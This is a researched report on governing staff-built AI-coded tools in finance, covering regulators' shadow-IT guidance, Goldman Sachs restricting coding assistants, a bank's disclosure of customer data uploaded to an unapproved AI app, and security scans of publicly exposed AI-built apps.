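Much of BaFin's guidance concerns firms that develop AI systems, not ordinary software written by an AI assistant. BaFin says firms should develop AI systems outside the IT function only when strictly necessary, and should follow the usual processes when they do. *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, also highlights the hidden dependencies and vulnerabilities that AI-generated code may introduce. Despite the summary's title, BaFin states that its guidance is voluntary and does not set supervisory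 expectations.

BaFin does not say how little checking is enough for a small tool. It says that self-service assistants that people fully supervise and that play no part in decisions need fewer controls than AI applications in critical functions. The alert-ranking script fits neither description neatly, because people make every decision about the alerts they investigate, but nobody supervises the decision to leave the rest unread.

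### Singapore's more direct approach to shadow IT

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021) explicitly cover shadow IT, which they define as technology that the IT department does not manage. The European regulation leaves it to its general rules on assets. Under the Singapore guidelines' section on end-user computing, financial institutions should control and monitor shadow IT, include it in their inventory of information assets, and update that inventory whenever something changes.

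Before staff use an application they have built or acquired, the institution should assess its risks, put suitable controls in place, test it and approve it. This is much easier for the analyst to understand than the eight paragraphs of Article 16. It is also less specific, since the section on end-user computing refers to "proper testing" but not to source code review or test data. In 2021, the authority described end-user computing as "simple applications" for tasks such as analysing data and producing reports, but staff with an AI assistant can now build much more elaborate ones.

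Other sections partly fill these gaps. Changes to information assets need assessment, testing, review and approval, and the approval should come from a board with members from both business and IT management. The guidelines also call for segregation of duties between development, testing and release. A colleague who edits a script on a shared drive and immediately starts using it would not meet that standard either.

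The Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines carry less legal force than the EU regulation. The authority considers how well an institution observes the spirit of the guidelines when supervising it, so a bank that ignored shadow IT could expect questions. But the authority states that the guidelines do not define the standard of care institutions owe their customers, so a customer harmed by an unapproved tool would need another legal basis for a claim.

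## How Goldman Sachs gave traders coding tools and withdrew them

A bank can avoid much of the work of testing and approving staff-built tools by limiting who may build them. Goldman Sachs set such a limit in October 2026, when it reserved AI coding assistants mainly for its engineers after letting traders and bankers use them for months. As recently as July, its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had praised the tools the traders and bankers were making.

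Nobody has reported that the failure of a trader's tool prompted the decision, so the case offers little evidence of the damage such tools do. It is more useful as an example of a compromise that other firms may find attractive, in which staff build a first version and engineers finish it.

### From praise to restriction

Goldman opened its own AI assistant to the whole firm in June 2025, according to *高盛收紧AI编程工具权限，部分交易员不满* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Employees use it to process documents, draft text and analyse data. Coding assistants such as Claude Code can do more, and they typically have the same access to files as the person using them.

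In a March 2026 podcast interview, Bloomberg's *Goldman CIO Marco Argenti on the Warp-Speed Improvements in AI*, Argenti described colleagues who found some spare time during the week and came back with "a perfectly working application". He did not specify whether they were engineers. In May, *Goldman Sachs' tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn't useful* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted him as saying there was "zero time between idea and prototype".

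In July, Argenti told Bloomberg News that traders and bankers had built tools with AI and passed them to the bank's roughly 12,000 engineers to improve. State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) recounts this and what followed. In October, Goldman updated its internal guidance to restrict Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools to engineers. The bank's "strats", who work across trading, quantitative research and software engineering, kept their access. Bloomberg News reported the change on 2 November.

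Traders had used the tools to monitor clients' trading flows, model market moves and positions, and produce text and graphics. Some were frustrated to lose them. Traders still have the in-house assistant, which can presumably do much of the writing, but Cornelißen reports that the affected teams have no internal substitute for the coding tools and are working more slowly again.

In April, for a different reason, Goldman removed Claude from the internal AI platform for its bankers in Hong Kong. The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says* attributes this to the bank's strict reading of its contract with Anthropic. Unlike the October guidance, which depends on people's jobs, this earlier restriction depended on where they worked.

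### Goldman's reasons and other people's guesses

Goldman's spokesperson, Nick Carcaterra, said the bank makes certain AI tools available "to determine the best use cases" across the firm. 凤凰网 reports that Goldman weighs productivity, risk management and other factors before deciding who should keep a tool long term. On this account, the traders had the tools as part of a trial that ended. Goldman has not said which risk mattered most.

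Commentators have suggested several possible reasons for the withdrawal. Cornelißen repeats a list from the trade site Techstrong that includes confidential information, unchecked code, and the information barriers between a bank's trading and advisory businesses. These barriers exist because bankers who advise on a merger know things that the bank's traders must not trade on.

Goldman already had a safeguard for information barriers. According to Rosa Del Mar (2026), an automated summary of remarks by Argenti, the bank ties every AI session to an identity that limits which data the session can read. A trader's coding assistant should therefore have access to no more data than the trader does. The safeguard is weaker for a tool's results, because the trader can save them in a folder that people with different permissions can open.

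Goldman seems more likely to have withdrawn the tools from traders because of unchecked code than because of access to data. Strats also work with trading data, so Goldman would have had reason to restrict them too if its main concern had been which data an assistant could reach. They differ from traders mainly in their engineering skills. This is an inference from whom Goldman restricted, and the bank has not confirmed it.

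Goldman has not mentioned cost. In the March interview, Argenti discussed "token anxiety", where people use AI less because they worry about the bill, and argued that central teams should manage costs so that other staff could concentrate on creative work. That makes cost a less likely motive, although spending may have risen since. Several desks may also have been unknowingly building the same tool, which would fit Goldman's reference to productivity, but no direct evidence supports this.

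Goldman is unlikely to have withdrawn the tools because it distrusted Anthropic. The guidance also covers GitHub's tools, and State of AI reports that Goldman's engineering teams run Claude-based agents for trade accounting and taking on new clients.

### Who answers for a tool after the handover

Suppose a trader asks Claude Code for a program that adds up each client's share sales during the day and warns when the total is unusually large. A client sells $10 million of shares, and the bank later corrects the amount to $9 million. The trading system records the correction as a cancellation followed by a new trade. The program ignores cancellations, so it reports sales of $19 million.

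An engineer who knows the trading system would probably check how the program handles cancellations. The engineer would also know the bank's data standards, security rules and design habits, which an outside assistant lacks unless someone supplies them. eFinancialCareers, a recruitment site, reports that Goldman is interviewing its best engineers and analysing their work to turn this knowledge into instructions for AI agents. Argenti said "the unwritten rules" are harder to capture.

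But the trader, not the engineer, has to decide how large a sale must be to deserve a warning and whether sales by two funds with the same manager should count together. A sensible division would make the trader accountable for the rule and the engineer for whether the program follows it.

This division works only if they write the rule down. A prototype often shows the engineer what the trader wants to see on the screen better than a document would. But it mixes the trader's choices with things the assistant happened to do, so the engineer cannot tell from the code whether the trader meant to ignore cancellations or never thought about them.

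Accountability also depends on how the engineer improves the program. An engineer who rewrites it from an agreed specification can explain the result, but one who only tidies the screen and fixes a few errors may become responsible for thousands of lines that nobody has read. If the engineer asks another assistant to improve the code and accepts its work unread, the tool has a new owner but still hasn't had an engineering review. A useful handover record would therefore state what the engineer examined, which version they accepted and who will maintain it.

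Maintenance matters more as banks replace products they used to buy. Argenti said in March that Goldman had already ended some contracts with outside software suppliers after building replacements with AI, and that he expected Goldman to build most small applications itself. A bank can call the supplier when a product it bought breaks, but for a tool that began on a trading desk, it needs a team that has agreed to respond.

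### Prototypes that are already in use

Under the July arrangement, engineers could check only the tools that traders handed over. A trader has good reason to hand over a tool that is too slow, needs more data or has to serve more people, but much less reason if the first version already does the job. Engineers might therefore never see some of the tools that traders rely on every day.

Other controls may have narrowed this gap. Rosa Del Mar reports that Goldman's AI systems can write source code but cannot turn it directly into a program that will run, because the bank requires a separate build and a digital signature that marks the program as approved. If this applied to every script, traders could not have run anything without going through the bank's process. But a script can often run inside an already approved program, such as Excel, and it is unclear how Goldman treated these cases.

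A trader may also keep using the prototype while an engineer works on its replacement. The bank could switch the prototype off, or allow it for a few weeks if the trader checks its totals against the official trading record. When the replacement is ready, someone has to remove the prototype, find any copies and cancel the logins they use. Otherwise colleagues using different versions may see different sales totals, such as $9 million and $19 million.

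The October restriction creates a similar problem, since taking away an assistant does not delete the programs it has written. Neither State of AI nor Cornelißen reports what happened to the traders' existing tools. If any are still running, the traders who built them can no longer use the assistant to explain or repair them, and may not be able to do either themselves. Strats would be well placed to take over these tools, because they understand both trading and software and still have access to the assistant.

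### Whether engineers can review it all

The table uses invented figures to estimate roughly how much work a compulsory handover might create at a bank of Goldman's size and at a much smaller firm. Suppose one in ten employees who are not engineers builds a new tool every month, and the first review of each tool takes four hours. Staff then change each tool four times a month, and each change takes half an hour to review. An engineer works 160 hours a month, and nobody retires any tools.

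| | Bank with 12,000 engineers and 35,000 other staff | Firm with 30 engineers and 970 other staff |
|---|---|---|
| New tools each month | 3,500 | 97 |
| Engineers needed for first reviews | 88 (0.7% of the total) | 2.4 (8%) |
| Tools in use after a year | 42,000 | 1,164 |
| Engineers needed to review changes by then | 525 (4.4%) | 15 (49%) |

On these assumptions, Goldman would have enough engineers for the reviews, although the work might overload the few who know a particular desk's data. The smaller firm would need half its engineers to review changes alone. At both firms, reviewing changes eventually takes far more time than reviewing new tools. Retiring unused tools and using automated tests to check minor changes would save more work than speeding up the first review.

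Traders' tools also compete for attention with the code engineers write. In the March interview, Argenti said the main aim of giving developers AI assistants was to increase their output. If each developer at a bank proposes twice as many code changes as before, and the bank later reverses the same share of them, the number of reversed changes also doubles.

If a colleague still has to review every change, doubling the number of changes per developer also doubles the number of reviews. A stable share of reversals would be encouraging, but the number of bad changes could still double. At a 2% reversal rate, 100 changes produce two reversals and 200 produce four. Reversals also include only faults that somebody noticed, and the $19 million total could go unnoticed for a long time.

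Incentives could make the shortage worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Argenti judges engineering teams by how quickly they turn an idea into a working feature, which shows up as a shrinking backlog. Argenti told Bloomberg that quality matters too. But an engineer who spends a day reviewing a trader's prototype does not shorten their own team's backlog unless the bank counts the review as part of the team's work.

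### Leaving access open under conditions

Other financial firms, including Norway's wealth fund and Pictet, have given staff outside engineering broader access. Pictet vetted Claude before rolling it out, but a firm also needs to set conditions for each tool that staff build with it.

Cornelißen argues that none of the suggested risks required Goldman to withdraw the assistants altogether. The bank could have required code reviews and had traders work in sandboxes, closed test environments where a faulty program cannot affect live systems. It could also have limited access to sensitive data, trained staff, and set rules for who runs a homemade tool and who approves it. Cornelißen acknowledges that outsiders do not know which of these safeguards Goldman already had.

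Applying all of these conditions to every tool would be expensive. Risk tiers let the bank save the most demanding checks for tools that could do serious harm. The table illustrates this with the reported uses at Goldman and a more dangerous use that nobody has reported there.

| Tool | Likely harm from a mistake | Reasonable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Charts and text that the trader checks before use | Usually small and visible | The trader registers the tool and checks each result |
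| A model of market moves and positions | The desk takes more risk than it realises | Someone else tests it against known answers, and an engineer or strat reads the calculations |
| A shared monitor of clients' trading | The desk misses a warning or exposes a client's orders | An engineer reviews it, limits it to reading data and agrees to maintain it |
| A program that places orders | Immediate losses | Engineers build it from the trader's prototype, which stays in the sandbox |

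A tool can move between tiers as its use changes, so the register could require a new review when a tool gets its second user, reads a new source of live data or becomes able to change anything.

An expiry date would help with tools that nobody thinks to report again. If every prototype stopped working after 90 days unless someone renewed it, the trader would have to hand it over, justify keeping it or let it go. This would suit an optional charting tool better than a monitor that the desk depends on, because an unexpected shutdown of the monitor could do harm. The firm should warn the monitor's owner and the owner's manager well before it expires.

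### What a restriction leaves out of sight

The case for Goldman's restriction is that it is quick and simple. The bank does not have to judge thousands of tools, and an analyst or trader cannot put a tool in the wrong tier by mistake. Goldman can also enforce it better than most firms could, because it can see how much each employee uses AI and staff generally cannot install software from outside the corporate app store. Traders can still take their ideas to a strat. Harrison (2026), in *Goldman's shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, expects more institutions to take AI tools away from traders and bankers, "for good reasons".

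The argument against the restriction is that traders still want the software and may have another way to make it. The restriction applies to outside agents that write and run code by themselves, but the in-house assistant uses models that can also write code as text. Unless Goldman has blocked this, a trader could ask the assistant for an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, and paste it in by hand. In March, Argenti compared AI with Excel, on which people built entire applications that nobody had predicted. A macro could contain the same mistake about cancelled trades, and the bank might find the macro harder to trace than a program made in a coding agent that logs its sessions.

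A trader could also describe the problem to an assistant on a personal laptop, possibly including client data. No report suggests that Goldman's traders have done either, and research offers mostly indirect evidence that bans lead people to hide the software they build. Goldman's locked-down computers would make it harder to bring a finished program back to work, but would not stop someone from typing client details into a phone.

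The restriction is easier to defend as a temporary measure, while the bank finds out what its staff have built and decides who will maintain it. Traders have a reason to report their tools before a bank withdraws an assistant, because they may want an engineer to take them over. Afterwards, they may fear that reporting a tool means losing it too, so the bank would need to promise a review before it switches anything off.

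## Customer data exposed at Community Bank and through AI-built apps

In May 2026, Community Bank, a small bank in southwestern Pennsylvania and West Virginia, disclosed that customers' Social Security numbers had gone into an AI application it had not approved. The bank had assets of $1.66 billion at the end of June, according to its parent company, CB Financial Services (2026). Nothing on the public record shows that anyone at the bank was building software, but the case is relevant to staff-built tools because people who build with an AI assistant often give it real data.

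### What happened at Community Bank

The main source is the *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) from CB Financial Services, Community Bank's parent company. US-listed companies use this form to announce important events between regular financial reports. On 5 May, the bank learned that someone had handled customer information with "an unauthorized artificial intelligence-based software application". On 7 May, the parent company judged the incident material, meaning important enough that investors should know about it, and it filed the form on 11 May.

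The information included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC's Radar* quotes Andrew Hoog of Board Cybersecurity, who called the combination "a full identity-theft starter kit". Customers could still use their accounts, and payments went through. The company expected no material effect on its finances, but it judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data.

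The company did not name the application or say how many customers were affected, and it was still investigating the cause. The bank gave more details in June. Pape (2026), in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, reports that an employee had uploaded the data, and that the bank says it contacted the application's supplier before a model could train on it. That would matter because a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data to other users, and deleting the upload afterwards doesn't remove what the model has learned. But the supplier had already received the records, so the bank still had to deal with a disclosure.

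CB Financial Services did not mention the incident in its commentary on second-quarter results, which it announced in July. It had spent $54,000 more on contracted services than a year earlier because of outsourced information security, but it did not link the increase to the incident. Its profit for the quarter was $4.3 million.

Several law firms have announced investigations on behalf of customers to find clients for possible lawsuits. One of them, CohenMalad, invited anyone who had received a notice from the company to get in touch. By early December, no customer count, lawsuit or regulatory penalty had become public.

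The employee may only have asked a chatbot to tidy a list. The law firm Wilson Sonsini presumes the employee wanted to work more efficiently, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Someone building a tool could expose data in the same way. The analyst with the alert-ranking script, for example, might paste last month's alerts into a personal AI assistant account to show how the bank lays out its data. Customer records would then have left the bank before the script existed, so even a thorough engineering review of the finished script would come too late to prevent the exposure.

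### Who had to tell whom

An incident like this one brings several duties into play, which Wilson Sonsini sets out.

| Source of the duty | Who bears it | What it requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05 of Form 8-K | The listed parent company | Tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after judging it material |
| State breach notification laws | The bank, which holds the customers' data | Tell affected customers and, in many states, the attorney general or another authority | Usually 30 to 90 days after discovering or confirming the breach |
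| Safeguards Rule under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy | The bank | Protect customer information with administrative, technical and physical safeguards | Continuous |
| Federal banking agencies' guidance | The bank | Manage AI risks when overseeing suppliers and keeping operations running | Continuous |

CB Financial Services filed two business days before its deadline of Wednesday 13 May. The four-day filing period starts when a company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident.

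Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first Item 1.05 filing to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool rather than an outside attack. Intelligize reports that, among the 153 cybersecurity-related 8-K filings Hoog has collected, it is the only one made under Item 1.05 in which the company expressly ruled out a financial impact. Other companies' lawyers will probably take note, but the filing records one company's judgement that the upload was material. The Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled that every upload of this kind is material.

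The public knows about the incident largely because the bank's parent is publicly traded and disclosed it to investors in a Form 8-K. A privately owned insurer or clinic would have to notify the people affected but would not file a Form 8-K, so journalists might never hear about a similar incident. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to how often regulated data ends up in unapproved tools.

None of the duties in the table falls on the employee. The bank can discipline the person who uploaded the data, but it has to notify the customers itself and satisfy its supervisors that its safeguards were adequate. A written ban on uploading customer data may not be enough. Wilson Sonsini expects customers' lawyers and bank examiners to ask whether the bank enforced its policies and had technical controls, such as software that blocks Social Security numbers from being sent to an outside AI service.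 In its filing, the company promised stronger controls and better monitoring. This doesn't establish that the earlier controls were inadequate, though a plaintiff's lawyer would surely ask whether they were.

The privacy rules also apply to tools that bank model guidance doesn't cover, because the duty to protect customers' data doesn't depend on the bank's size, the tool's complexity or whether the tool counts as a model. Community Bank is far below the $30 billion in assets at which federal regulators expect their April guidance to be most relevant. As a state-chartered bank, it is also outside the OCC's November framework.

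### What the scans found

Many people have built apps with AI and published them where strangers could open them, often without realising it. Two security companies searched for such apps in 2026.

The Israeli company Red Access reported in May that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible web assets made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 (a similar app builder) and Netlify (a hosting service). Reports differ on how many held sensitive data. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a similar figure. But according to The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), which summarises Red Access's own report, roughly 5,000 assets looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those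 held sensitive data.

The lower figure is the better measure of harm. It roughly matches the count in SOFX's *RedAccess Finds 5,000 Vibe-Coded Apps Leaking Corporate and Medical Data* (2026), which reports that close to 2,000 assets, about 0.5% of the 380,000, appeared to expose real private data. SOFX adds that WIRED journalists checked several of the apps themselves.

In November the security company Claroc published a scan of apps that people had made by describing them to Grok, the AI assistant from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). Popular AI (2026) reports in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* that Claroc collected 43,601 addresses under grok.me, where SpaceXSI hosts the apps, and tried nearly all of them. Of the 37,571 apps still online, 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a sign-in, and the other 1,993 blocked access.

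Claroc's researchers loaded each app's first page once, then used automated screening and manual review to judge what the apps contained. Most were harmless. According to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026), the majority were games, landing pages and calculators, although PYMNTS's *35,000 Exposed Grok Apps Reveal Vibe Coding's Hidden Cost* (2026) describes them all as business applications. About one in ten contained internal business or personal data, which would be roughly 3,600 apps.

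Claroc also estimated that between 650 and 800 apps held private data, a range it extrapolated from a sample (Cornelißen, 2026, *Grok Build*). Separately, Claroc rated the material in about 2% of the open apps, or some 700, as high or critical severity.

| | Red Access, May 2026 | Claroc, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Built or hosted with | Lovable, Replit, Base44, Netlify | Grok |
| Open to the public | 380,000 web assets | 35,578 apps |
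| Looked corporate, or held internal or personal data | About 5,000 (1.3%) | About 3,600 (10%) |
| Held sensitive or private data | More than 2,000 (0.5%) | 650 to 800 (about 2%) |

The percentages don't show that Grok's users are more careless than other people, because the companies used different definitions and a "web asset" may be less than a finished app. Claroc's 94.7% covers only published apps whose addresses Claroc could find, and an app that many people visit is probably easier to find than one that only its maker opens. An app with its own sign-in screen could also count as open, because the screen loads for anyone.

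Both companies sell security services and benefit from alarming results. But SpaceXSI took down the apps its own staff had made, which suggests that at least those findings were sound.

### Whether regulated firms were among the owners

Apart from SpaceXSI and its sister company X, Claroc could identify 30 organisations whose internal data appeared in the open apps. Twenty-six have more than 1,000 employees and six are in the Fortune 500. The 30 organisations work in fields including construction, energy, healthcare and defence. Claroc did not publish their names.

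The clearest examples of regulated data come from healthcare, where separate rules cover patient data. One app was a searchable list of more than 3,500 employees of a hospital group. Another contained a briefing on one intensive care patient, including laboratory results. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) gives two more examples in its headline. Red Access's findings also included medical records, and Anintent, an unsigned blog, mentions summaries of conversations with hospital patients and a health company's internal list of clinical trials in the UK.

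There is much less evidence for financial firms. Axios lists financial data among the material that Red Access found, but almost any company has financial data, and none of these reports identifies a bank, insurer or investment adviser as the owner of an app. It is also unclear who made the apps. Axios attributes the problem to employees without engineering or security training, which fits how these products are sold, but engineers in a hurry could have made some of them.

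### How a private tool becomes public

Three mistakes explain much of the exposure, and a builder can make all of them while the app appears to work perfectly.

The simplest way to expose data is to publish an app to everyone by accident. Grok keeps an app private until its maker clicks "Publish". In the paid account that Claroc used, the next screen offered "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you", with the first already selected. Many people would take "Anyone with the link" to mean only the people they send the link to.

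But the link doesn't stay secret. Each Grok app has its own address, usually random words followed by grok.me. When someone opens the app, their computer looks up that address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Some companies record these lookups and let customers search them. About half of the apps Claroc found had names in the four-word pattern that Grok suggests. If Grok chose each word from a list of 2,000 (an invented figure), there would be 2,000^4, or 16 trillion, possible names. That would be too many to guess a particular app's name, but these companies' customers can find any name that has been recorded by searching the lookups.

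OpenAI's ChatGPT also gives each app its own address, which can end up in the same records. But when Claroc's researchers shared a test app there, ChatGPT restricted it to "Only me", so a stranger who found the address could not have opened the app until the researchers changed the setting.

A safer default doesn't prevent every mistake. SpaceXSI says its employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected, yet Claroc found 24 open apps made by staff at SpaceXSI and X. They included a confidential onboarding plan for a new salesperson and a sales map of 594 accounts. Some staff may have changed the setting, used personal accounts or published before the company introduced the safer default.

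Missing access rules are harder to spot. An app that stores records has a page that runs in the visitor's browser and a database that runs on a server. The database should check every request to read or change a record. Hiding a button on the page doesn't protect the records, because a visitor with some technical skill can send a request directly to the database.

Claroc's researchers had Grok build two apps with made-up data to see what protection it would add without being asked. One was a contact list, which Grok gave a database but no sign-in. The researchers added a contact from a browser window where they weren't signed in, and the next visitor saw the new entry.

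The other was a customer list for a sales team of four. When somebody signed in, the code added them to the team before checking whether they belonged to it, so everyone passed. The list still looked well protected because Grok had added buttons for signing in with Google or X. Using a Google account that nobody had invited, the researchers viewed every customer, edited one record and deleted another.

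The customer list checked who users were (authentication) but had no working check on what they were allowed to do (authorisation). A sales manager testing it would sign in and see the customers, as would the other three members of the team. The fault appears only when an outsider tries to get in, and a builder focused on the team's needs may never try that. The blank-country fault in the alert-ranking script went unnoticed for much the same reason.

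The last mistake is to put a password or key in code that visitors can read. A browser downloads a page's code to run it, and anyone can inspect that code with the browser's built-in tools. One contractor's timesheet app contained the passwords for all 18 of its accounts in plain text. A key to a database or a paid online service would be just as easy to copy. Secrets should be kept on the server, where visitors can't read them. The owner must also replace any that were exposed, since someone may have copied them before they were deleted from the page.

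### Who could have noticed

The builder could have found most of these faults without reading any code, given a short list of things to try.

| Mistake | What the builder sees | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The app is open to everyone | It opens normally | Open it in a private browser window while signed out |
| The database lacks access rules | Colleagues sign in and see the right records | Sign in with an account that nobody has invited |
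| The page's code contains a secret | Nothing unusual | Run an automated scanner that looks for passwords and keys |

Popular AI recommends the private-window check, which takes about a minute. That check would not have caught the fault in the sales team's list, because the list did ask visitors to sign in. Passing all three checks doesn't prove that an app is secure either, because a database may show an outsider an empty page and still answer a request sent in another way.

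An employer can look for these apps with the same kind of records that Claroc used. When staff open a Grok app on the firm's network, their computers look up its address, and the firm can log those lookups. If a hospital's log shows 40 employees opening the same grok.me address every morning, somebody has probably built a tool that a whole department relies on. The IT team can then open it and see what it contains. This method misses apps that people use only on their phones or at home. The firm also has to know which addresses to look for, and new app builders keep appearing.

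The platform is in the best position to find open apps, because it hosts all of them and stores their sharing settings. It can't always tell which ones are open by mistake, since the maker of a game wants strangers to play it. But it could warn anyone who is about to make a database of names and birth dates public, or require a second confirmation.

The people whose records were exposed were the least able to discover it. The intensive care patient, for example, had no reason to search for an app that somebody at the hospital might have made.

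### How the platforms and owners divided the blame

SpaceXSI argues that no app becomes public until its maker chooses to publish it. Claroc agrees that makers publish deliberately but objects to the option preselected on the next screen. These positions are compatible, because someone can decide to publish an app without deciding to show it to everyone. The maker is responsible for putting a patient's details into the app. But SpaceXSI chose the default and supplied the code, so it is hard to place all the blame on a maker who accepted both and could not judge the code. Whether that makes a supplier legally liable is a separate question.

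According to Anintent, none of the three platforms it mentions from Red Access's report denied that the exposed apps existed, but they objected to how Red Access had disclosed them. This kind of objection can be fair, since publicity may lead criminals to data that is still exposed.

Claroc published on 10 November, only two days after it contacted SpaceXSI and one day after it reported 22 more staff apps. SpaceXSI removed all 24 staff apps but left other users' apps online. Two days later, Popular AI found no confirmation that the company had changed the default for everyone or secured the remaining apps. Meta had reacted more forcefully in October. It switched off sharing through its Muse assistant immediately after a researcher reported that DNS records revealed the addresses of some shared items.

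This argument has barely touched on the owners. Claroc withheld the 30 organisations' names, which avoided directing attackers to them but also spared them public questions. The patient will probably learn of the exposure only if the hospital finds the app and sends a notice. To write an accurate notice, the hospital would need to know who had opened the briefing. Claroc's researchers opened it, but nobody has established whether anyone else copied data from the open apps. If the app kept no record of its visitors, the hospital may never find out.

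## Financial advisers who build their own tools, and the records they must keep

A financial adviser who builds a calculator with an AI assistant without keeping records may be unable to explain, months later, how it produced a figure that a client has based their spending on. US advisers must keep many records of their work for years, but the rules mostly cover what they tell clients, not how their software works.

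### What advisers have built

Tim Witham, the only adviser at Balanced Life Planning in Kentucky, used Claude in early 2026 to build a replacement for YCharts, a commercial program for investment research and client proposals. Financial Planning reports that his version imports a client's holdings from planning software and adds public data, such as fund fees and past performance. If a client has too much money in one company or sector, the tool shows what would restore the balance. It also compares each holding's value with its purchase price, which affects the tax on a sale. A wrong purchase price could therefore leave a client with an unexpected tax bill.

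Financial Planning's *Interested in vibe coding?* reports that Witham reviews the results and asks the assistant for its method when he is unsure of a result. Steven Crane of Financial Legacy Builders in Ohio, also in the article, checks more thoroughly. His tool turns client data into summaries of income, spending, debts and net worth. Before entering real figures, he tests it on sample data, compares the results with trusted spreadsheets, and types in strange values to see what breaks. He also verifies everything by hand before a client sees it. Checking by hand works for summaries because a person can add up the totals again, but it would be much harder for a tool that simulates thousands of possible futures.

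IDX Advisors, an asset manager in Arizona with around ten employees, used Claude Code to replace research applications from Morningstar and FactSet. Its founder, Ben McMillan, puts the saving at $150,000 a year, according to Kevin McLaughlin of The Information.

Jake Northrup, who describes himself as a non-technical founder, relied on outside help instead of building a tool himself at Experience Your Wealth, a firm with three staff and 78 clients. He first committed $7,500 to a freelance developer who did not understand the industry, and got a partial refund and nothing usable. The firm's outside IT and security company then set up a private AI assistant called Rocky. Staff paste in material from a client's record, and Rocky drafts an answer that follows the firm's usual approach. Specialists built Rocky, so it is not an example of vibe coding, but it shows that a very small firm can get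 technical help.

| Builder | Tool | Client data it uses | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Witham | Portfolio analysis and rebalancing | Holdings and purchase prices | Witham |
| Steven Crane | Financial summaries | Income, spending, debts and assets | Crane, by hand |
| IDX Advisors | Investment research | None reported | Not reported |
| Jake Northrup's firm | Assistant for planning questions | Meeting transcripts, tax documents and other client records | Staff review every answer, and an outside company controls the system |

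Financial Planning mentions no outside engineer for Witham's tool or Crane's. At a one-person firm, the adviser approves the tool, repairs it and bears the consequences if it fails, so it is fairly clear who is accountable. But the adviser may not be able to explain an old result, and no colleague can check the explanation.

### How many advisers want to build

These examples may not be typical. Kitces and Henry-Moreland (2026), in *AI 'vibe coding' tools are making the AdvisorTech Map bigger, not smaller*, argue that few advisers are becoming software makers. Most advisers do not think of themselves as technologists and are fairly happy with the software they buy. In a survey, the median adviser rated it 7.3 out of 10. Even in Builder FP, a community for advisers who make their own tools, members mostly fill gaps between commercial products, for example by turning old Excel calculators into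 small apps or combining reports from several programs into one.

Time is another deterrent. Taylor Stewart, an adviser who also sells planning software, told Financial Planning that spending 40 hours building a tool available for $20 a month is fun but a poor use of time. If an adviser's time is worth $100 an hour, those 40 hours are worth $4,000, enough to pay for the subscription for more than 16 years.

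Two articles in the trade press describe more enthusiasm, though neither gives a count of the advisers involved. In *When vibe coding goes wrong*, Williams (2026) wrote in September of advisers who "rush to build their own AI tools". In Britain, Professional Adviser's *Advisers turn to DIY AI builds but urged to approach with caution* (2026) reported that some advisers, including Dennis Hall of Yellowtail Financial Planning, were beginning to create their own systems.

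The two accounts are compatible, because an adviser who is satisfied with commercial software may still want a small calculator to go with it. The survey is better evidence that few advisers want to replace their main software than that few will build anything. Salinger (2026) reported in *Claude has entered the chat. Will tens of thousands of RIAs reply?* that Anthropic has launched Claude for Financial Advisors, with Schwab as the only partner that holds clients' assets. The product might reduce advisers' need to build their own tools, or it might lead more of them to do so by introducing them to an assistant that can help.

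Small add-on tools can still do serious harm. An adviser may build a calculator for retirement contributions or withdrawals in an afternoon, and a client may rely on its answer for decades.

### Which record rules are binding

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has separate recordkeeping rules for investment advisers, who give advice for a fee, and broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. Some firms are both.

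SEC Rule 204-2 (eCFR, *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*) applies to advisers that are registered with the SEC or required to be. Advisers registered only with a state follow that state's rules. Under Rule 204-2, an adviser must keep written communications, including internal ones, about any advice it gives or proposes. It must also keep its compliance policies and details of each order to buy or sell securities. It must keep most of these records for at least five years after the end of the financial year in which it made the last entry. An adviser that stores records electronically must have procedures to protect them from loss, alteration and destruction, and must store a duplicate separately.

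Rule 17a-4, reproduced in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires broker-dealers to keep all communications about their business, including internal memos and any approvals, for at least three years. They must keep some core records, such as ledgers, for six years.

Rule 17a-4 also governs how broker-dealers store electronic records. It once required a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. According to an SEC guide, amendments kept this option and added an alternative, a complete audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and it must let the firm recreate the original record.

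The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees broker-dealers, suggests in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that firms monitor the prompts they give to generative AI and the answers they get back. Monitoring "may include" logging both and tracking which version of the AI model the firm used and when. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, describes this as much more specific than the previous year's report. But FINRA presents these steps as things that firms "may want to consider".

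| Source | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 204-2 | Investment advisers registered with the SEC | Communications about advice, orders, some calculations and compliance policies | Binding |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Business communications, approvals and many other records, stored with an audit trail or in a form nobody can rewrite | Binding |
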